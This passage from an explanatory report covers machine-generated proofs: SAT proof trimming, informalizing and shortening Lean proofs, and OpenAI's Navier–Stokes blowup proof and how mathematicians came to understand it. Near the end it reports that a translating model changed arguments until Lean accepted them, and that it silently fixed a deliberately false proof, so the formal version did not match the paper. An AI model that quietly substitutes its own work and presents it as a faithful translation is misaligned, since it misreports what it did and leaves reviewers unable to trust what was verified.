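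The complete proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte file of the cubes, from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. This file is nearly three thousand times smaller than the full proof but no more explanatory, because it records only how to divide the computation into cases.

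### Trimming a proof to its core

Software can also remove the parts of a SAT proof that contributed nothing. Suppose a solver receives four clauses, numbered 1 to 4 below, and derives three more:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x
4. y or z
5. x or z (from 2 and 4)
6. x (from 1 and 2)
7. the empty clause, a contradiction (from 3 and 6)

A trimming program works backwards from line 7. It first marks lines 3 and 6, which produced line 7. Line 6 is marked, so the program checks it and marks lines 1 and 2. Nothing later used line 5, so it has no mark and the program deletes it without checking it. Among the original clauses, only 1, 2 and 3 are marked. They form an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is contradictory on its own. The fourth clause, "y or z", is not needed for the contradiction.

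Solvers usually record the clauses they derive but not which earlier clauses each came from, so the checker has to work this out. To check line 6, it assumes that x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true and line 2 forces it to be false, so line 6 follows from these two lines. At line 7 there is nothing to assume, but line 3 already makes x false, and the same conflict follows from lines 1 and 2. The checker therefore never needs line 6, and its proof is shorter than the solver's. When it has a choice, it can also choose clauses that are already marked, which tends to keep the core small. The widely used checker *DRAT-trim* can output the remaining constraints, the shortened proof and a dependency graph.

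Heule, Hunt and Wetzler (2013), in *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs*, describe cores as "small explanations" for diagnosis. This description is fair when someone has a long list of requirements and wants to know which ones conflict. In the example, we can even use the core to predict exactly what happens when a clause is removed. Removing "y or z" leaves the formula unsatisfiable, while removing any of the other three clauses makes it satisfiable.

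Not every core is this informative, because backward checking does not guarantee the smallest core and a list may have several. If the list also contained "not y", then "x or y", "not x" and "not y" would form a second core, and "x or not y" would no longer be necessary. A clause outside one core may therefore belong to another. The clause "y or z" cannot help produce a contradiction, because z appears nowhere else and setting it to true satisfies the clause whatever x and y are.

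Heule, Kullmann and Marek do not report a trimmed core for 7825, but their simplification gives a rough one. Every two-colouring of the numbers leaves at least one of the 7,336 remaining triples all one colour, so the other 2,136 are unnecessary. Further trimming might find a smaller set of triples that is enough to cause the contradiction, but a reader would still have thousands of equations and no explanation of why they conflict or why the conflict first appears at 7825.

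The colourings of the numbers up to 7824 come closer to an explanation. Once 2520 is red, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring. Among them, 5180 and 5865 are both red, and 625 and 7800 are both blue. But

5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825².

The first equation forces 7825 to be blue and the second forces it to be red. This explains the final step in two lines and gives the rest of the computation a definite goal, much as Winker's conditions did for the Robbins problem. However, it replaces the original question with the question of why those four numbers have forced colours, and the only known answer is the computation.

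The Pythagorean triples proof also does not cover three or more colours. Heule and his co-authors conjecture that a similar limit exists for every number of colours. They also ask whether their own theorem has a proof that people can read, and allow that it may not. They suggest it is even conceivable that the limits all exist but have only gigantic proofs, which grow so quickly with the number of colours that the general conjecture cannot be proved in the usual foundations of mathematics.

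### The difficulty of finding short proofs

A core shows what one proof used, but a better search might find a much shorter proof. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that no efficient method can always find such a proof in resolution unless P = NP. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

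More exactly, let r be the size of a contradictory set of clauses and s the length of its shortest resolution proof. An efficient method would always find a proof in time polynomial in r + s, so whenever a short proof exists, it would quickly find one at most polynomially longer. Atserias and Müller show that it is hard even to distinguish sets with a proof shorter than r^c from sets with none shorter than 2^(r^(1/d)), for constants c and d that can be close to 1 and 2.

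Atserias and Müller turn the search for proofs into a test of whether an arbitrary formula F is satisfiable. They construct a second formula that, roughly, encodes the statement that F has a resolution proof of contradiction with a certain length. If some assignment satisfies F, this statement is false and has a short refutation, which follows the assignment through the alleged proof and finds a true alternative in each line until it reaches the last line, which has no alternatives. If F is unsatisfiable, any refutation of the statement is exponentially long, if one exists at all. (To prove this, Atserias and Müller had to use a harder version of the second formula.) A fast method for finding short proofs would succeed in the first case and fail in the second, so it would reveal whether F is satisfiable.

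The length of a solver's proof is therefore weak evidence about the length of the shortest one. Trimming is still efficient, but it only removes steps from an existing proof, and it doesn't guarantee a result close to the shortest. If P differs from NP, no efficient procedure can guarantee this for every formula.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish whether any particular formula is hard. The Pythagorean formula could have a much shorter resolution proof that a suitable search would find. The theorem also concerns proof length, whereas an explanation may need a concept that resolution cannot express briefly, as in the chessboard example. A short proof may also explain very little, as with Wolfram's 307-step proof.

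The format of the 200-terabyte proof also lets a solver introduce new variables. This makes the format more powerful than resolution, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But searching for good definitions of these variables is probably hard too. Atserias and Müller cite an earlier result about Extended Frege, a strong proof system that permits new abbreviations. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved that if the RSA encryption scheme is secure, no efficient method can always find nearly shortest proofs in this system.

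## Software that explains formal proofs and lets readers question them

Unlike a SAT solver's proof, which is only a list of clauses, a Lean proof usually has headings, named lemmas and references to known results, because whoever wrote it, whether a person or a program, had to state intermediate claims and cite theorems from a library. Software can use this structure to answer some questions about the proof exactly. It can also use the structure to write an explanation in ordinary prose, but Lean's kernel cannot check that explanation.

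### What Lean records

This Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even. It is a variant of an example in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025).

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) : Even a ∧ Even b → Even (a + b) := by
  intro ⟨⟨r, hr⟩, ⟨s, hs⟩⟩
  have key : a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) := by
    rw [hr, hs]
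    rw [Nat.add_add_add_comm]
  exact ⟨r + s, key⟩
```

In Lean, a number is even if it equals r + r for some r. Each instruction in the proof is a tactic. The `intro` tactic assumes that a and b are even and names the resulting facts hr (a = r + r) and hs (b = s + s). The `have` tactic states an intermediate claim, which the two indented `rw` tactics prove by rewriting. The first replaces a with r + r and b with s + s, and the second regroups the sum using a library theorem. Finally, `exact` supplies r + s as the number that, added to itself, gives a + b.

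Lean can display the proof state before and after every tactic. The proof state consists of the facts available so far and the remaining goal. Before the first rewrite, the goal is a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). After it, the goal is (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s), and the second rewrite makes the two sides identical. A reader can therefore see what each tactic did without working it out.

Lean also records which theorems each proof cites, and one command traces these citations back to list every axiom behind a theorem. A reader can use this list to check whether the proof relies on the axiom of choice or contains `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean temporarily accepts where a proof is missing. The online tools in *AXLE* (2026) list the dependencies of each theorem and definition in a file. A program can use these lists to draw the dependency graph and find every result that relies on a particular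 lemma.

This information settles some conceptual questions, such as whether a proof uses a particular hypothesis. We can delete the hypothesis and run Lean again. If this causes an error, the proof needs the hypothesis, though the theorem may still be true without it. For example, x² − 1 is not prime for any integer x greater than 2. The natural proof factors x² − 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1) and uses the hypothesis that x is greater than 2 to show that both factors exceed 1. That step fails at x = 2, and so does the theorem, because x² − 1 is 3. The step also fails at x = 1, but the conclusion is still true because 0 is not prime. The conclusion is false only for 2 and −2, so the hypothesis excludes many integers for which it is true. Lean can locate the step that uses the hypothesis, but someone has to look for counterexamples to find out what the theorem requires.

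The dependency graph also doesn't show which dependencies matter. In the proof about even numbers, choosing r + s is the key idea and regrouping the sum is routine, but the graph records both the same way.

### Turning tactics into prose

Translating a formal proof into ordinary mathematical prose is called informalization. Hattrori and his co-authors first have a language model write a short description of every theorem and definition in Lean and Mathlib. The model starts with the most basic ones so that later descriptions can draw on earlier ones.

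For each new proof, their program extracts the tactics, the proof states before and after them, the theorems they cite and a syntax tree showing which tactics belong to which intermediate claim. It then selects a handwritten template for each tactic. The template for `intro`, for example, has the form "Assume that … From now on, we will show that …", and a language model fills in the gaps using the proof states and the library of descriptions. For the proof above, the result would be roughly:

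1. Assume that a = r + r and b = s + s. From now on, we will show that a + b is even.
2. We show that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s).
   - By the assumptions, the goal becomes (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s).
   - By regrouping the sum, the two sides become the same.
3. Since a + b is r + s added to itself, it is even.

The model summarises the most deeply nested parts first. Here it would reduce the second item and its two sub-steps to "substituting and regrouping gives a + b = (r + s) + (r + s)". It would then combine this with the other items: "Write a = r + r and b = s + s. Then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), so a + b is even." In a longer proof, the model can leave out more routine detail at each level of nesting. Proofs with little nesting go through fewer rounds of summarising, and Hattrori and colleagues found that trivial steps are more likely to remain in them.

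They tested the method with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,242 steps from 38 proofs, and one of the researchers judged 89% of the descriptions correct. Without the library of descriptions, this fell to 83%. Without the templates, it was about 54%, mainly because the model left out necessary information or added irrelevant details. However, the templates also raised the share of descriptions containing false information from 2.5% to 5.2%, because fuller descriptions gave the model more opportunities to make mistakes. The proofs averaged about 33 steps, so a typical one would have one or two false descriptions before the model began to summarise.

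To evaluate the summaries, the researchers used 17 calculus proofs that they had translated by hand from a textbook into Lean. They listed 108 key points in the textbook versions and gave each summary full, half or no credit for each point. Recursive summarising scored 0.857 and summarising all the steps at once scored 0.833, a gap of only two or three points out of 108. More importantly, four of the 17 summaries written all at once included reasoning that was absent from the original or had serious logical faults, while the recursive ones had no significant problems of this kind. One summary written all at once, about the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers, relied on a "prior conclusion" that did not appear in it.

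This is a favourable test, because the Lean proofs followed textbook proofs and already had a sensible structure. The method also produced a readable version of Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but people had organised that proof too. A machine-written proof may be divided in unhelpful places, and a recursive summary would preserve those divisions.

### Choosing the important steps

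A summariser also has to decide which steps matter. *ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 150 proofs from automated reasoners, 50 each on biology, recipes and drone flights. The proofs use simpler logics than Lean's and contain at most 100 conclusions. The models had to pick out the steps that contributed most, summarise the proof and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot or a school pupil. Two graduate students did the same tasks for comparison.

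One of the proofs concludes that a drone should be at warning level 5 because a propeller has come off and the drone is unbalanced. The human-written message to the pilot includes this cause. The smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, instead wrote that a warning of drone damage had triggered a level 5 warning, which restates the last few inferences correctly but leaves out the cause. Several other models chose the final two steps as the key ones, although these only assign the warning a level and show that it still applies.

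To measure this tendency, the researchers gave each step a depth between 0, for the final conclusion, and 1, for the starting facts furthest from it. The students' choices averaged about 0.4, and above 0.5 for drones, while most models' choices were much closer to the conclusion. Depth is a crude measure of judgement, though, since SmolLM3-3B came nearest to the students' average but sometimes chose the conclusion as the most important step.

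Five people then rated the writing of four models and the students. The models' summaries scored between 3.76 and 4.00 out of 5 for faithfulness, while the students' scored 4.80. Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-4.1 mini were rated almost as highly as the students for how much of the reasoning they covered (4.63 and 4.60, against 4.80), but they were wordier and often copied technical terms from the proof. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly wrote that two classes were "equivalent" when the proof showed only that one contained the other. It still did well on automatic scores that compare a model's text with a human reference, so those scores are a poor substitute for checking the logic.

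Jobanputra and colleagues argue that favouring late steps makes the messages worse. An expert rated messages for 20 drone proofs in which a model had chosen late steps, and the models' average scores for appropriateness ranged from 2.5 to 4.2 out of 5. But the study had no comparison messages based on earlier steps, and Mistral scored higher in it than in the main evaluation. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are only weak evidence about later models.

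### Proofs that readers can run

Even a good summary answers only the questions its writer thought of. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) connect a written proof to a Lean version so that readers can try their own examples.

First, a coding agent translates the written proof into Lean. It is instructed to keep the claims in the same order, introduce each one with `have`, and label each block with the matching written step. A second language model links the claims and variables in the two versions. The system then compares successive proof states to find which facts each step introduces and which earlier facts it uses, and builds a dependency graph. To run an example, it fixes the input and has Lean simplify the facts at each step. If x is 2, n = x² − 1 becomes n = 3. A language model writes sentences with gaps for these values, and the software inserts the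 values that Lean computed.

The page for the theorem about x² − 1 has a slider for x. Readers can set x to 2, see that the conclusion is false, and find the steps that fail. They can also click on n to see which later steps use it.

Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with the system and another pair with written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair and later answered questions from memory. An instructor who did not know which tool they had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the system in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. Answers to the other questions averaged 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after using the system and 1.67 after using the chatbot. Thirteen of the students preferred the system, but it did not make them better at putting scrambled proof steps back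 in order.

One question asked the students to generalise the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square, to test whether they could use the proof's idea in other cases. The proof multiplies the two outer factors to get p = n(n + 3). The inner factors multiply to p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². A student with a middling score in the explorable group realised that the two products only need to differ by a constant, and that the number added at the end must change with it. If the factors are r apart, for example, the products differ by 2r² and the number to add is r⁴. A student with a middling score in the chatbot group noticed the constant difference but kept the + 1.

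The study does not show that the formal proof caused the improvement. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples in the explorable version but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions, so quick access to examples may explain much of the difference. Kambhamettu and colleagues reply that the formal proof made this quick access possible. That is true of their system, but an ordinary program could also compute examples for theorems as simple as these. The study was small, covered four short proofs and did not test how much the students remembered later.

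The system's dependency graph is less reliable than one taken from Lean's finished proof, which contains the exact dependencies. For one of the proofs in the study, the system recovered 19 of the 22 connections. It compares proof states to find dependencies, and this misses some because a tactic that completes a goal may use several facts without introducing a new one. The researchers plan to extract the dependencies from the finished proof.

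### Shorter proofs and clearer proofs

Other programs leave the proof in Lean and try to make it shorter. Language models that learn to prove theorems usually get a reward only for correctness, so their training doesn't favor short proofs. One model's proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal version.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a model to shorten machine-generated Lean proofs. A simple program first removes tactics that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process repeats from the shortest valid proof. The model learned from its own successful attempts, so it needed no supplied examples of good simplifications. Average length fell from 334 tokens (the words and symbols of the Lean code) to 75 on one set of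 competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on harder university competition problems. Three of four Olympiad proofs shrank by more than half.

Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Refactor*, gave a general-purpose language model a searchable collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies. The model shortened competition proofs by over 70%, but proofs from research projects by only just over 20%. *NanoProof* (2026) removes redundant tactics, partly to make proofs more readable. In a typical training run, it simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic.

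Shorter proofs are not always faster to check. Gu and colleagues found that most of their shortened proofs were faster, but some became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief command to try every case. Lu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between length and checking time. In *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formal mathematics, one batch of shortened proofs used less memory but took longer to check.

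Whether shortened proofs are clearer depends on what the program removed. In one example from Gu and his co-authors, the original 320-token proof of a formula for a sequence states the formula three times, each inside the last. The 34-token version is clearly better because it is a plain induction with three starting values and one general step.

Another example is to prove that the prime 181 divides term number 2015, counting from zero, of a sequence that begins 1, 2, with each later term being four times the previous one minus the one before that. The original proof includes a lemma that moving ten places along the sequence reverses the sign of the remainder modulo 181. Term 5 is 362, or twice 181, so terms 15, 25 and so on up to 2015 are also multiples of 181. The shortened proof, which has 82 tokens instead of 324, shows directly that these terms are multiples and leaves the calculation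 to automation. It omits the sign reversal, which explains the pattern and predicts the remainders of all the other terms.

Sometimes neither version contains the best idea. In one problem, the task is to prove that abc = −56, given 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19. The original 214-token proof subtracts equations to express b and c in terms of a. The shortened 11-token proof states that a = −4 and leaves the rest to automation. A person might add the three equations to get a + b + c = 5, then subtract this from each equation to find 2a, 2b and 2c. The shortened proof is much easier to read but explains less than either of the other arguments.

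Automatic measures of usefulness have the same weakness. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of a sample of OpenAI's formal proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Such claims do not reduce the kernel's work, but some may still help a reader follow the argument. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) turns parts of generated proofs into separate, reusable theorems, which may suit readers better. The evaluations by Gu's and Lu's groups measure length, speed and compatibility between versions of Lean, not whether people understand the results better.

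### Checking the explanation

The kernel guarantees that a shortened Lean proof still proves its theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that prose based on the proof is correct. This matters because the informalization and ProofTeller tests both turned up errors. Even in the explorable proofs, where Lean computes the numbers, a language model writes the sentences around them and determines where each number goes. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers may trust a wrong example more because a formal proof is behind it. They suggest that readers check the mathematics themselves and that teachers inspect important proofs before students use them.

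The written and formal proofs can also both be correct but take different routes. When the system translated a proof that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, the written version factored the expression as (n + 1)(n − 1), while the Lean version began by substituting n = 2k + 1. The Lean version passed Lean's check, but the links between the two proofs failed. The same kind of mismatch occurs in research mathematics, for example between OpenAI's paper and Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

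Translating the explanation back into Lean would be a partial check. A failed translation might expose a gap, but a successful one would be harder to interpret, because the translating program could have repaired a mistake without mentioning it, or the explanation could describe a different valid proof from the one it was supposed to explain.

An explanation is easier to test if it makes definite claims. Suppose someone explains the result about 181 by citing the sign reversal and the value of term 5. We can state and prove both claims in Lean, then derive the result from them alone. This would confirm that the explanation accounts for the theorem, even if the original proof took another route. If the explanation also claims that the original proof depends on a certain lemma, we can check the proof's dependencies for it. But Lean cannot check whether the sign reversal is the main idea or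 a natural thing to look for, so a mathematician still has to judge that.

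## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the effort to understand it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that these equations can break down: the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time. AI agents had found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean had verified a formal version of it. Specialists therefore had good reason to believe the theorem before they understood why it was true.

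For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = ν∆u + f and ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and ν∆u is internal friction, which tends to smooth out differences in velocity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Whether smooth motion always stays smooth had been open since Jean Leray's work in 1934, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of its Millennium Prize Problems. The official statement has four versions. In A and B, the motion stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

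An outside force drives the flow in OpenAI's proof. An infinite force could easily produce infinite speed, so the difficulty is keeping the force smooth, even at the moment of breakdown, while the speed grows without bound. The fluid's total kinetic energy must also stay bounded.

### The manuscript and the first reactions

OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, asking some to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to disprove it. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the groups' most useful insights and pass them on. It also showed agents how others had just solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and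 about 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version of the proof.

The written proof is 166 pages long. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the result but had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "the paper is not written for humans". He complained that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

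OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* begins with about four pages on the physics of the flow, followed by an 18-page outline of the proof, so a specialist could learn fairly quickly what the construction does. It was probably harder to work out why each piece has the form it does, and which of the remaining 140 or so pages depend on it.

Other AI-assisted proofs had the same problem. In August, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had used language models to prove a breakdown result for the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Scientific American, they verified the proof in Lean but found the models' English explanation barely readable, and began working through it step by step.

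### A shrinking vortex and its missing force

One can choose any velocity and pressure, substitute them into the first equation and define the force as whatever is left over, so that the equation holds automatically. OpenAI's task was therefore to design a flow that becomes infinitely fast while the force stays smooth. The other terms in the equation may become infinite, as long as the infinite parts cancel.

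The basic flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Near its centre, fluid spirals inwards and escapes upwards and downwards along the axis. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, just as a skater does when she pulls in her arms, although viscosity carries some of the spin back out. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core's radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2), its length to τ^(1/2−h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the radius shrinks by a factor of ten and the speed grows by slightly more than a factor of ten. The volume falls by a factor of nearly 1,000, so the core's energy falls by a factor of about nine or ten even though its speed grows without bound.

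Far from the axis, the fluid only circles around it, more slowly at greater distances. This outer flow satisfies the equations exactly with no outside force. But joining it to the core leaves an imbalance of momentum in the ring-shaped region between them, and the force needed to correct that imbalance becomes infinite at the moment of breakdown.

OpenAI's proof makes the fluid itself carry the missing momentum by adding small, rapidly oscillating motions, called pulses, to the ring. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse can still transport momentum. Suppose half the fluid in a pulse moves outwards at speed 1 and circles 1 unit faster than its surroundings, while the other half moves inwards at speed 1 and circles 1 unit slower. The outward velocity and the extra circling velocity each average to zero, but their product is 1 in both halves, because (−1) × (−1)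 is also 1. Angular momentum therefore flows steadily outwards.

The pulses come from an instability of the vortex. Fluid that circles too fast is flung outwards, and if the vortex's rotation slows quickly enough with distance from the centre, this fluid arrives among fluid that is slower still. Its excess speed grows, which pushes it further out. A tiny outside force can start a pulse, which then grows by drawing energy from the vortex. But the vortex also shears the pulse, because fluid at different distances from the centre moves at different speeds, and this shortens the pulse's wavelength until viscosity damps it out. Each pulse therefore grows and fades quickly, and smaller, faster pulses follow as the breakdown approaches.

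The instability limits which combinations of angular and vertical momentum the pulses can carry. The proof uses two families of pulses, which transport the two kinds of momentum in different proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pulse of size 1 transports angular and vertical momentum of (1, 1) in one family and (1, −1) in the other. Transport grows with the square of a pulse's size, so pulses of sizes a and b transport a total of (a² + b², a² − b²). Sizes 2 and 1 give (5, 3), but no sizes give (3, 5), because b² would have to be −1. The possible totals form a cone, and the vortex has to be designed so that the missing momentum lies inside the cone.

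This requirement explains some odd features of OpenAI's vortex, such as its slight upward bias. In a perfectly symmetric vortex, the instability would be too weak near the middle plane. The bias allows differences in vertical speed to help the pulses grow there.

The pulses cancel only the largest part of the imbalance, and the smaller errors that remain may point outside the cone. The proof corrects these errors with small additional pulses that match the original ones. If the size of a pulse changes from a to a + c, where c is small, its square changes by 2ac + c². The main term, 2ac, can be positive or negative, so small adjustments can correct an error in any direction. The c² term leaves a smaller error to correct in the next round. Repeating the process and adding up the corrections leaves a force that is smooth right through the breakdown.

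### How this differs from convex integration

Cancelling an error with the average effect of fast oscillations is also the central idea of convex integration, a method that Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi developed for the Euler equations. It starts with a flow that nearly satisfies the equations and repeatedly adds finer oscillations to cancel the remaining error. Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol used a version of it to show that the Navier–Stokes equations can have more than one finite-energy solution from the same starting point, if solutions only have to satisfy the equations in a generalised, averaged sense.

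Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how OpenAI's construction differs from convex integration. In convex integration, the mathematician designs the oscillations to cancel errors. One common type consists of separate jets whose combined effect can match a wide range of errors. In OpenAI's proof, the pulses must at least approximately satisfy the equations for small disturbances of this particular vortex, and the cone describes the resulting restriction. Some convex-integration proofs prescribe short bursts of oscillation, whereas the bursts in OpenAI's proof are short because the vortex amplifies each pulse before viscosity destroys it.

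The comparison shows that the new step for a specialist to learn is how a collapsing vortex generates the oscillations that cancel its own error. Cancelling errors with oscillations was already familiar, and so was much of the theory of the instability. Lei and Ren show that, in a simplified vortex that does not vary with height, the pulses grow exactly when a known criterion for instability is met.

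### Making the proof readable

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the most detailed explanation. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) appeared by the end of September and covers the vortex. Part II followed in November and covers the pulses. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution, but they changed parts of OpenAI's argument. They introduce a simpler linear model of the core, which explains the choice of some of its starting values. They match the pulses to all of the missing momentum at once, whereas OpenAI matched only its largest part, and they omit some intermediate pressure calculations. They also state exactly what the pulses require of the vortex, so a reader can start with Part II and take those properties for granted.

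Their version is longer than the original, at more than 280 pages. As with the four-colour theorem, length is a poor guide to how well people understand a proof. The key idea fits in a paragraph, but to rebuild the argument from it, a reader needs the reasons for many intermediate choices, and OpenAI's manuscript gave too few of them.

By late October, about seven weeks after the announcement, the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that specialist groups had largely grasped the ideas. They could do this before Part II appeared in November because understanding the ideas does not require checking every estimate.

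Specialists also corrected the early impression, reported in September by Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, that OpenAI had used the same broad approach as Alpöge and Buckmaster. Lei and Ren describe two different mechanisms. Alpöge and Buckmaster's forced Euler proof builds successively finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow made from the earlier layers. OpenAI's pulses instead supply the momentum that a separate, collapsing vortex lacks. The early impression was understandable because both proofs amplify oscillations and use a smooth force.

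Specialists have also begun to make predictions about the construction. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) studied flows with a shrinking core that is exactly symmetric about an axis, as OpenAI's is. They proved that such flows stay smooth under certain conditions if the outside force is analytic, a stricter requirement than smoothness. A force of zero is analytic. If OpenAI's flow breaks down as claimed, its force may therefore be tiny near the breakdown in the moments before it happens, but it cannot be zero throughout any region around it, however small.

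This also limits what one can infer from the unforced result that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced on 20 November. An unforced Navier–Stokes breakdown cannot be OpenAI's flow with the force removed. It has to violate one of the theorem's other conditions, for example by having a core that is not exactly symmetric. Parts of OpenAI's mechanism might still be useful in such a proof, but the vortex would have to change.

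So far there is less evidence that people can reuse the ideas on other problems. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) rewrites an older exact solution in the coordinates that OpenAI used for its vortex. The paper shows that the coordinates are convenient elsewhere, but it does not use the pulses.

An AI result from May 2026 was much easier to explain than the Navier–Stokes proof. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs for large n, because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. An OpenAI model disproved this by replacing the grid with points from larger number systems. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and explained it in a companion paper released with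 the announcement. Number theorists already knew these systems well, so the explanation could focus on why they help with a geometry problem. The Navier–Stokes proof also combines known ideas, but it needs a specially designed vortex and a long series of corrections, and it was first released without such a companion paper.

### The paper and the Lean proof

OpenAI described its Lean files as formalisations of the results in its papers. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares individual steps of the written proof with the closest results in the Lean files. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to point out discrepancies and then checked both versions by hand. The manual check mattered because their prompts told the model that they already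 suspected a mistranslation, which could have encouraged it to report one.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation N that differentiates a function in a fixed direction. The function depends on two periodic variables and has an average of zero. The lemma bounds the result of reversing N. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the original function F, but the Lean version needs m + 5:

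- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in C^m ≤ C_m · ‖F‖ in C^(m+4)
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ in C^m ≤ K_m · ‖F‖ in C^(m+5)

Here C^m means that size is measured using all derivatives up to order m, and C_m and K_m are constants. Both proofs split F into waves. Reversing N can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³, and these have a finite sum over all frequencies. The Lean proof sums terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, so it needs one more derivative. Its estimate is weaker, but the functions involved can be differentiated any number of times, and the estimate was enough to complete the proof.

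The other, more substantial mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem are identical. The paper considers their difference w inside a large ball and shows that effects near the ball's edge become negligible as the ball grows. It bounds one of these effects, which comes from pressure, using only the size of w and a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation that helps to recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof splits the expression for this effect differently and needs only an easier case of that theorem, but its bound also depends on how steeply w varies. Bastounis and his co-authors found that the obvious route does not recover the paper's bound from the Lean one. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time, while the paper's may fail at exceptional moments.

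These changes happen because the translating program keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, whether or not the code still follows the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

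They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result applies to the worst case, so a patient reader can still compare a particular paper with its code.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and his team does not claim that the paper is wrong. Their two detailed examples concern technical estimates, not the vortex or the pulses. The examples show that the Lean proof does not certify the paper line by line, but they are not enough to show that the two proofs rest on different key ideas.

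The mismatch still matters to anyone who explains the result from the paper, because the paper's intermediate claims must be checked separately. Lei and Ren's readers, for instance, rely on them having checked the mathematics themselves. What the proof depends on can also differ between the paper and the Lean files. A dependency graph taken from the Lean files would show that the uniqueness argument does not need the harder theorem about the Riesz transform, although the paper's argument does.

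## The October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts: cataloguing and measuring AI proofs

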